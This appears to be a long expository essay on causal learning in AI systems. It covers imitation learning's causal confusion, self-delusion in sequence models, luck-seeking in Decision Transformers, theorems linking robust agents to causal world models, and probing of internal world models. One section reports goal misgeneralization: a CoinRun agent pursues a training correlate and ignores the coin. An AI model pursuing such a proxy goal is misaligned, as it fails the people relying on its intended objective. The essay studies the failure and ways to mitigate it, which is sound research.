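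Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames at a time and the light comes on one frame late. Copying the light is then correct for 19 of the 20 frames, so the network scores well on recordings. It misses the first frame, when the driver saw the pedestrian. Once the network is driving, nobody else presses the brake, so the light never comes on and the car never brakes.

Extra information can make a network trained to imitate an expert perform worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, where one of two networks also received the car's past positions. That network predicted new recordings of expert driving better than the other (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision counts varied widely.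 In their own test with the video game Pong, printing the player's previous action on the screen also improved the network's predictions but made it play worse.

Their repair searches for the causes of the expert's actions:

1. Describe each observation by *n* separate factors. Each factor may or may not influence the expert, which gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs.
2. Train one network to imitate the expert under all of these graphs, by blanking out a random set of factors each time and telling the network which ones.
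3. Let the network act under different graphs and record the reward. Alternatively, ask the expert what to do in situations where the graphs lead to very different actions.
4. Estimate from the results which factors to keep.

Guided by the reward, this method found the correct causes in two simple control tasks within tens of episodes. It needs observations that divide into meaningful factors. It also needs either a trial in the environment or an expert to consult, which the recordings don't provide, and asking the expert did not work on the video games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids the need for a trial or an expert by assuming that the misleading factor is the previous action.

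### Robots with longer memories

According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), the vast majority of imitation-trained robot policies use no history, or only one or two frames, to avoid causal confusion. A robot with so little memory cannot remember which drawers it has already searched.

Recent experiments suggest that this caution about long histories is partly out of date. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies with different amounts of history and data. Long histories did little harm on many tasks when the network design was suitable and there were enough demonstrations. With half the usual data, they still hurt performance on some tasks. One design from earlier research often failed badly with long histories, which may explain some of the earlier warnings.

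In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot that had to enter a seven-digit password, so it needed to know how many buttons it had already pressed. They trained the network to track this number, which should have directed it to the right information. Its accuracy improved on new expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the recordings covered too few of the histories a robot can produce, especially those with mistakes and corrections. Replacing the full history with a few key moments, such as each button press, worked much better.

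These findings are compatible if more demonstrations help mainly by adding new kinds of history. More data cannot remove a correlation that holds in every demonstration. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that close their grippers on nothing and lift them anyway, because closing was enough to predict lifting in the successful demonstrations. The paper reports that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise the success rate while leaving such shortcuts intact.

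### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

An imitator can also fail because the expert knew something that it does not. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, learns from records of the expert that an opened box always contains the prize. That is correct for the expert's choices. But if the model picks a box without knowing where the prize is, its chance of success is 1/2:

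P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The model will still predict the prize with certainty, because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

In a longer example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But the model also treats its own choice as evidence, as if the expert had made it. The expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best, so this multiplies the odds by six. The probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33% after a loss, when it should have fallen to 8%.

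Ortega and colleagues show three runs of this model. In one, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. In another, it settled on a wrong machine, and in the third it settled on the best one. When they changed the calculation to treat the model's own choices as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

Language models can make the same error because the words they produce become part of the text they continue. For example, someone who writes down an exact date has usually checked it, so a model that guesses a date may continue as though a well-informed writer had supplied it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text reveals what the writer knew, and large when the text is ambiguous.

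Recordings alone generally cannot correct the error, however many there are. If the model opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2, no recording shows what happens next, because the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what the right action would have been. If only recordings are available, correcting the error requires assumptions about what the expert knew.

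### Asking for actions that went with high reward

Some systems learn from records of both actions and rewards. A *Decision Transformer* is a sequence model that predicts which action was taken, given the situation and the total reward that followed. To use it, someone specifies a high reward, and the system takes the predicted action.

Learning from recorded behaviour can select for luck. In a gamble simplified from *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022), a safe action always earns 1 point, while a risky one earns 1 point half the time and loses 6 otherwise.

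| Action | Episodes on record | Earned 1 point | Lost 6 points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Risky | 100 | 50 | 50 | −2.5 |

Of the 150 episodes that earned 1 point, 50 used the risky action. A model asked for 1 point therefore takes the risky action a third of the time, and its average reward is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17. Always taking the safe action would earn 1. More records would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. If the risky action occasionally earned 5 points, a model asked for 5 would choose it every time.

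In Paster and colleagues' version with three actions, the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at best, out of a possible 1. They prove that this kind of model can reliably reach a target only if knowing that the target was reached gives no information about how chance events turned out. Their own method groups episodes independently of luck. It targets a high *average* reward within a group, and it scored the full 1 point.

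*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives a more favourable account of imitating successes. In the gamble above, the recorded behaviour averaged −0.75, so asking for 1 point improved on it. Russo proves that exact imitation of successful episodes never lowers the success rate, provided that "success" faithfully represents the goal. Repeating the process with new episodes would raise the share of safe choices from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. But progress can be very slow. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round closes only 1% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better one.

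The guarantee no longer applies if success means exceeding a cut-off, which Russo treats as a proxy for the true reward. A moderately high cut-off can speed up learning, but a very high one favours actions with erratic results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that asking for a high reward favours actions with a high upper tail over those with a high average. Luck in the environment matters less when a language model writes text, because each word it chooses is added to the text with no chance event in between.

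### Going where the coin had always been

An agent that collects its own experience can also learn a correlate of its goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

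Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how little the coin affected the agent's behaviour in *CoinRun*. Over 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, an agent trained in the same way got the coin 59.13% of the time. A crude policy that kept moving right and sometimes jumped ran into it 55.50% of the time. They think the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often. Their own method used images from the new levels to produce two candidate goals, and a person chose between them. With this method, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time.

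Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. It gave high estimates near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place where the critic's estimates were highest. Apparently, the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, while the part that chose actions had learned to move right.

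Unlike the dog, the agent had not mistaken a correlation for a causal effect. Moving right did cause it to reach the coin in training, but only because the coin was always at the right-hand end, and nothing in training showed that the coin could be anywhere else.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that selecting training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable result reduces the problem. An agent that ignores the coin does badly when the coin is away from its usual place, so this method favours such levels, provided someone has made them possible. The problem also affects current robot models. *Seeing Is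 Not Reaching* (2026) reports that shortcuts based on the instruction can override what a robot sees when its target has moved.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Pearl argues that systems which only fit observed data can answer questions about associations, but not about interventions or counterfactuals. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that such a system can learn how to find out what causes what, and then do so once it can act.

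Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent purely by imitation on episodes with five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph each time. In each episode, an expert set every variable in turn, observed the effects, and then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act for itself on graphs where D was the strongest influence on E. It carried out the experiments, discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched rules based on correlations.

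The result is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' argument, because this expert had no hidden knowledge. It chose its experiments without knowing the graph, and its later actions depended only on results that the learner could also see. The expert in the example with the boxes, by contrast, knew where the prize was, so it never had to look for it.

Passive training works here only if the recordings include interventions and their results, and the learner can intervene when it meets a new system. Merely watching the new system was not enough. Explanations also helped in a harder task with images. When an object stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, the recordings did not show which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape.

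Lampinen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Given four worked examples of experiments, it could identify a relevant property that had never been the answer in those examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Internet text contains many reports of experiments, which provide evidence about interventions even though the model only reads them. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) similarly argues that language models pick up real causal regularities from scientific text because the people who wrote it understood the causes.

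The graphs in these experiments were small and had no feedback. Lampinen and colleagues expect practice in acting to produce more robust strategies than imitation alone. The password experiment suggests that recordings should show experiments going wrong as well as right, because an agent that has seen only flawless experiments may not know how to continue after its own first mistake. Researchers have since tested directly how well language models experiment.

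## Theorems on what an adaptable agent must know about causes

An agent can do well in one fixed environment without knowing what causes what. A dog that has learned from many wet walks not to press the barometer's button behaves sensibly without knowing anything about air pressure. Its ignorance matters only if something changes, such as somebody else starting to move the needle. Since 2024, researchers have proved that an agent that copes with enough such changes, or enough different goals, must have learned a good deal about causes.

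The idea predates the proofs, going back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*. People usually quote it as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that it establishes much less. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, and Conant and Ashby count that fixed response as a model. But the response could be the same in every state, as with a heater that is always on, which contains no information about the house.

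### Reading a causal model off an agent's decisions

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. The environment changes through *local interventions*, which alter a variable by a rule that refers only to that variable, such as setting it to a fixed value, adding 3 to it, or swapping yes and no. "Set the needle to match the weather" is not local, and it would create a loop if the needle influenced the weather. Local interventions are well defined on any graph, so the theorem can use them without presupposing the graph it is meant to recover. An analyst can also mix them, making one with probability q and another otherwise.

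The theorem applies to an agent that has low regret under every mixture of local interventions. Anyone who knows the agent's utility function and what it would decide under each mixture can work out an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The model is exact when the regret is zero, and for small regret the error in each probability grows at most in proportion to the regret.

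The result requires that the best decision depend on the environment, since otherwise an agent could ignore the environment. It also holds only for "almost all" environments. In one exception, a variable affects only how widely another variable varies and never changes the average utility of any decision, so no decision can reveal it.

Richens and Everitt explain the proof with two hidden yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no decision, using the example of two diseases and a painkiller. The following figures are invented. An AI decides whether to give a painkiller to simulated patients, who may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither. It cannot see which diseases a patient has, but it is told of any intervention. Because of its side effects, the painkiller is worth −1 to a patient with neither disease. It is worth +1 to a patient with one disease and +2 to a patient with both. Withholding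 it is worth 0. An analyst knows these values and can switch either disease on or off, but she does not know how common the diseases are or whether one causes the other.

She first cures X in everyone. Suppose 20% of patients then have Y. The painkiller is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, so a good agent withholds it. This single decision shows only that the average is below zero.

To find the size of the average, she applies this intervention with probability q and otherwise gives the patient Y but not X, in which case the painkiller is worth +1. The average value is now −0.6q + (1 − q), which is positive when q is below 0.625 and negative when q is above it, so the AI switches from giving the painkiller to withholding it at q = 0.625. The analyst sees only the switch, so she solves 0.625g + 0.375 = 0, where g is the original average. This gives g = −0.6, so 20% of patients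 must have Y. She repeats the procedure for three other interventions.

| Intervention | Best decision | Mixed with | Decision flips at q = | Probability this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch X off | Withhold | Y only | 0.625 | Y: 20% |
| Switch X on | Give | Neither disease | 0.4 | Y: 50% |
| Switch Y off | Withhold | X only | 0.667 | X: 25% |
| Switch Y on | Give | Neither disease | 0.444 | X: 25% |

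Switching X on raises the chance of Y from 20% to 50%, so X affects Y. Switching Y on or off leaves the chance of X at 25%, so Y does not affect X. The analyst has found the graph, X → Y, and all its probabilities without examining a patient.

The AI could not have made these decisions from correlations alone. When nobody intervenes, 27.5% of patients have Y. The reversed graph, Y → X, fits the records of these patients equally well, but it implies that curing X leaves Y at 27.5%. An AI acting on the reversed graph would switch at q = 0.69 in the first row of the table. For q between 0.625 and 0.69, it would give the painkiller to patients who are better off, on average, without it.

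For longer causal chains, the procedure starts from the direct causes of utility and works back to their causes. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the same intuition: an agent that can control its utility despite disturbances must account for everything upstream of it. The recovered model therefore includes variables the agent never observes, as in the example. It leaves out anything that does not influence what the agent is scored on, which may differ from what its designer wants.

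### How much regret the recovery tolerates

If the AI is allowed a regret of up to 0.04, it can choose either action whenever their values differ by no more than that, so its switch in the first row could come anywhere between q = 0.60 and q = 0.65. The analyst's estimate for Y would then be between 17% and 23%, or between 40% and 60% with X switched on, so she could still be sure that X affects Y. If the allowed regret were 0.2, the ranges would be 0% to 33% and 8% to 100%. Because these overlap, she could no longer be sure. Richens and Everitt's procedure includes an arrow only when the error bounds rule out its absence, so it can miss weak causes but does not add false ones.

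They tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments of this size, with two hidden variables and an arrow in a random direction. The simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions satisfied its regret bound. With a bound equal to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention, the procedure still found the correct graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing the direction. The result is encouraging, but a two-variable graph is the easiest possible case.

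### What a causal model makes possible

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a causal model that includes all shared causes can compute the expected utility of each decision after an intervention and choose the best. In the example, the painkiller has an average value of −0.075 when nobody intervenes, so the AI should withhold it. If an outbreak then gives X to a randomly chosen third of patients, the model gives an expected value of 1/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × (−0.075) = 0.45, so the AI should start giving the painkiller. Small errors in the model's probabilities lead to proportionally small regret. The same model works for any other utility that depends on these variables.

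This calculation requires knowing which intervention has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends planning with a causal model to cases where the agent doesn't know what has changed. The agent keeps probabilities for the possible changes and for the current state of the world, and plans using both.

The theorem implies that no training method can reliably produce a robust agent from data that don't determine the causal model, such as the table for the staff course. Richens and Everitt say that adapting to new conditions contains a hidden problem of causal discovery. Neither direction of the theorem guarantees that training will produce a robust agent.

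### Decisions that change the environment

The agent in the theorem is told which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt argue that this does not weaken their conclusion, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope if told, by ignoring the information. Two other assumptions are more restrictive. The agent must be robust to interventions on every variable that influences its utility, including hidden ones, and its decision must not affect those variables. Most tasks for robots fail this second condition, but diagnosis and prediction usually satisfy it, as does the painkiller example, where the drug affects the patient's utility but not the diseases.

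Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, drop the assumption that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment. In one of their examples, an AI that knows the month decides whether to run a sprinkler. The month affects rain, rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the grass is wet, and the AI gains utility from wet grass but loses some by using water. As before, they recover the rest of the causal model from changes in the best decision. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent's policy is enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

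Their proof needs other information instead. An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, assumes that the agent's decisions are optimal and that the analyst already knows the arrows around the decision and the probabilities for every variable the decision directly affects. In the sprinkler example, the analyst would have to know in advance how watering and rain affect the grass, and could then recover how the month affects rain. This version is therefore of little help in checking whether an agent has misjudged the direct effects of its own actions.

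### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues obtain a related result by varying the goal instead of the environment. Their agent sees the full state of a finite environment and takes one action at a time. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed *transition probability*, and the agent can reach every state from every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent with a failure rate of δ succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as an ideal agent.

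If an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on all goals of depth up to n, where n is at least 2, its policy determines an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| Transition probability | Failure rate | Goal depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.316 |
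| 0.5 | 0.9 | 451 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |

Even an agent that often fails must have learned a great deal if it succeeds a fixed fraction as often as the ideal agent on very long tasks. The result is weaker for rare events. In the last row, the possible error is twice the event's probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 60% of the time. The robot must push the door 50 times and choose which of two results to aim for: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. When r is small, "more than r" is the better choice, and when r is large, "at most r" is. An ideal agent switches at r = 30, the median number of openings, which shows that the probability is close to 30/50. Fewer pushes would give a less precise estimate.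 The proof requires only a modest set of these either-or goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every possible task.

The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. An agent that has to light a lamp at once needs to know only which button is more likely to work. It would press the same button whether the chances were 90% and 30% or 60% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such immediate goals places no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

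They also tried to recover the probabilities from trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, with errors shrinking roughly as 1/√n.

### Causes that a many-goal agent can ignore

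The transition probabilities describe what happens when the agent acts, so they contain causal information about its actions, but not necessarily every causal relation within the environment. Suppose the state at each moment includes both the air pressure and the barometer reading. To plan, the agent must know how each action changes the joint probability of the next pressure and reading. It does not need to know which of the two causes the other, because both causal graphs can produce the same transition probabilities.

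Whether the missing arrow matters depends on what the agent can do. If one of its actions is to push the needle, the transition probabilities include the result of pushing it, and an agent that can pursue many goals will have learned that this does not bring sunshine. An agent without that action may be misled when someone else pushes the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

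### Average performance and hidden states

A bound on the worst failure over a whole class of goals is a strong assumption. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces it with a bound on average regret over a set of test goals, and allows agents that choose partly at random. The tests are bets on whether an event will follow a sequence of actions. If one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that picks the wrong side one time in ten loses 7.5% of the achievable success rate. If the chances are 51% and 49%, an agent that always picks the wrong side loses only about 4%. Low average regret therefore requires an agent to choose correctly mainly when one side is much more likely to win. When the agent sees the full state, its choices across a range of such bets still determine the transition probabilities approximately, on average, though some individual estimates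 can be badly wrong.

In Pearl's terms, Nayebi's result recovers the effects of interventions but generally not counterfactuals. The transition probabilities do not show what would have happened had the agent acted differently on a particular occasion, just as a drug trial does not show how a particular patient would have fared on the other treatment.

When part of the state is hidden, simple bets reveal less about what an agent predicts. An agent may make the same bet on an event whether it believes the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting of this kind may not determine the agent's predictions. He instead offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. As the lottery's chance rises, a good agent switches to it at the event's probability, so the switching point reveals that probability.

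An agent also needs memory when part of the environment's state is hidden. If two histories end in the same observation but clearly favor opposite bets, an agent that remembers them identically must often be wrong after at least one of them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that are not told how their environment has changed. If two versions of the environment require different actions in the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories when it gets there.

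One experiment used a small grid with a corridor that led to a fork. The agent knew which arm to take, but in one version the "up" and "down" controls were swapped. Guessing would succeed half the time, but an agent without memory reached the right end only 19% of the time, because the two versions gave it contradictory training and it often dithered at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time. When they returned to the fork after trying one arm, their internal states almost always showed which version they were in.

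Yamin and colleagues also give conditions under which someone could decode the effects of actions from an agent's memory. The main one is that the memory is enough to predict how well each action would do on a range of one-step test goals. This is close to assuming the conclusion, since making those predictions already requires knowing a good deal about what each action does. Their result about separate memories is more informative because it assumes less.

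### How little a specialist needs to know

Most trained systems pursue one objective in one environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much the best policy for a single reward reveals about the environment. It assumes that the agent sees the full state and that, beforehand, all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ ways to assign an action to each state. By symmetry, each of these policies is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits of information. This holds for every reward that is not constant across states.

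For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy provides about one fortieth of a bit for each. An agent can therefore perform one task perfectly while carrying very little information about how its environment works. The much richer models in the other theorems come from requiring the agent to succeed across many goals or interventions.

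### Whether the agent has or uses the model

These theorems all concern what an analyst could work out from an agent's policy. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show that the agent's network represents a causal model or uses one to choose its actions. The painkiller AI could in principle just look up the right decision for each mixture of interventions in a long list. An analyst who knows what the painkiller is worth could still convert that list into a causal model.

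A list of this kind soon becomes impractical. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions: leave it alone, swap its values, set it to yes or set it to no. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, before counting mixtures of interventions. A causal model of the same ten variables needs at most 40 probabilities if each variable has at most two direct causes. If a network trained on a small fraction of the million cases handles the rest correctly, it is probably using something closer to the 40 probabilities than to the list. This is a plausible guess, and checking it requires looking inside the network.

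A more serious objection is that real agents may not meet the premises. Nobody has shown that a large AI system has low regret under interventions on everything that influences its score. The CoinRun agent failed under a local intervention, since it ran past the coin when the coin was moved. Partial robustness probably brings partial causal knowledge, as Richens and Everitt expect, and the experiments with imperfect agents support this. But those experiments used two hidden variables in one case and 20 states in the other, and how far the pattern extends is uncertain.

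The 2024 theorem is easier to apply in its contrapositive form: if an agent's decisions reflect a wrong causal model, then under some intervention it must do worse than it could, however well it performed in training. The theorem does not identify that intervention or show that it will occur, and the loss may be small. When the analyst mixed cured patients with patients who had only Y, for example, the AI with the reversed arrow made mistakes only for q between 0.625 and 0.69, and it lost at most about 0.1 per patient.

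## Causal knowledge inside trained networks

An analyst may be able to infer a causal model from an agent's decisions even if the agent's network contains no such model. To find out what networks do contain, researchers have trained them on small worlds with known rules, then examined and altered the numbers inside the networks. They trained most of these networks only to predict the next item in a sequence, which is also the first stage of training a language model.

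Causal information is *present* in such a network if someone can read it off the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. It is *used* if changing it changes the output. It supports *new interventions* if the output stays correct after changes that never occurred in training. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, make a related distinction between a predictor, a representation and a causal model, and complain that researchers call all three "world models".

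An activation can correlate with a network's output without influencing it, just as a barometer's reading correlates with the weather without causing it. Finding information in an activation therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. To show that, researchers have to intervene on the activation and check whether the output changes.

### A board inside a game model

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap enemy discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves such as "A4", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another version had an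 error rate of only 0.02% even though its training data excluded every game that opened on square C5, a quarter of all possible games.

The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate networks that read information from activations. On the best layer of Othello-GPT, a probe classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a probe on an untrained network. Linear probes, which are simpler, had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour, and linear probes can read the board in those terms.

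To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one square had changed. They let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards. The internal board is therefore a cause of the predicted moves.

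On another 1,000 altered boards, which could never arise in legal play, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions. No game in the training data includes a disc changed by hand, so this is some evidence that the network's knowledge supports new interventions. But it tests only the step from board to legal moves. The network receives only lists of moves, so the experimenters had no way to tell it that a disc had been changed and edited its internal board themselves.

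Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, also learned the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy. Rohekar and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, point out that a board describes only one game and omits the process that generates the moves. They propose recovering a causal graph of a game from the network's attention matrices, which record how much each position in the sequence draws on earlier ones. Such a graph is evidence that causal structure is present, but showing that the network uses it would require edits like those to the Othello board.

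### A street map that looked incoherent

Predicting legal moves can require very little knowledge. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that ignores the board and chooses columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

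They therefore tested longer sequences, using routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. *Compression* measures whether the network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, when the destination is also the same. *Distinction* measures whether the network finds the continuations that are possible from one place but not from another.

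| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from routes that the random-walk network produced, and it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so random errors could not explain the result.

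A detour is an intervention on the route. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn the network considered least likely, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of turns. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Random moves probably help for much the same reason randomised trials do. A shortest route includes a street only when it leads to the destination, but a random walk includes turns regardless of where they lead.

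Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same random-walk network. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the activation pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for one next to the destination. The network then chose the correct turn from the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It chose that turn 8% of the time when they added the pattern for a random intersection instead, and never without the edit.

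The network makes errors mainly because its signal for the taxi's current intersection weakens on long journeys. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, so another intersection's pattern can then dominate, and the network outputs a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The test journeys made this more likely because origin and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69.

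An incoherent set of routes therefore does not prove that a network has an incoherent map. But compression was still well below 1 after the repair, and a good map is of limited use if the network cannot determine its position on it. The original criticism is also stronger for the shortest-route network, where Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

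Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's force law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions.

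The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three did not include distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

The same approach gave less favourable results for Othello networks. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on small new tasks that depended only on the board, and checked whether they gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored about 0.70 out of 1 whether or not it had first learned Othello. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. This is consistent with the editing experiments,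 because a network can use a board to predict moves without relying on it when it learns another task.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more specific reason for the failure with orbits. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places, and its internal map of space was still blurred after training. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise to the inputs during training, and varied how many past positions the network received.

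| Past positions available | Fit of a linear probe for force (R²) | Fit of a linear probe for the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The activations of the network given 100 positions represented an ellipse, as in Kepler's account, while those of the network given two represented a force, as in Newton's. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse over the force.

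The difference should matter after an intervention. Suppose a collision knocks a planet onto a new orbit. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions from before the collision is now wrong, but the law of force still holds. Two positions from after the collision are enough to apply it. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to generalise better for this kind of reason, but their probes show only that the information is present.

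### Repeating causal facts

Language models learn from text, which often states outright what causes what. Zečević, Willig and colleagues argue in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that these models merely repeat such statements. Someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many mountains, or by reading it in an encyclopaedia. A language model learns it the second way, and Zečević and colleagues do not count that as understanding.

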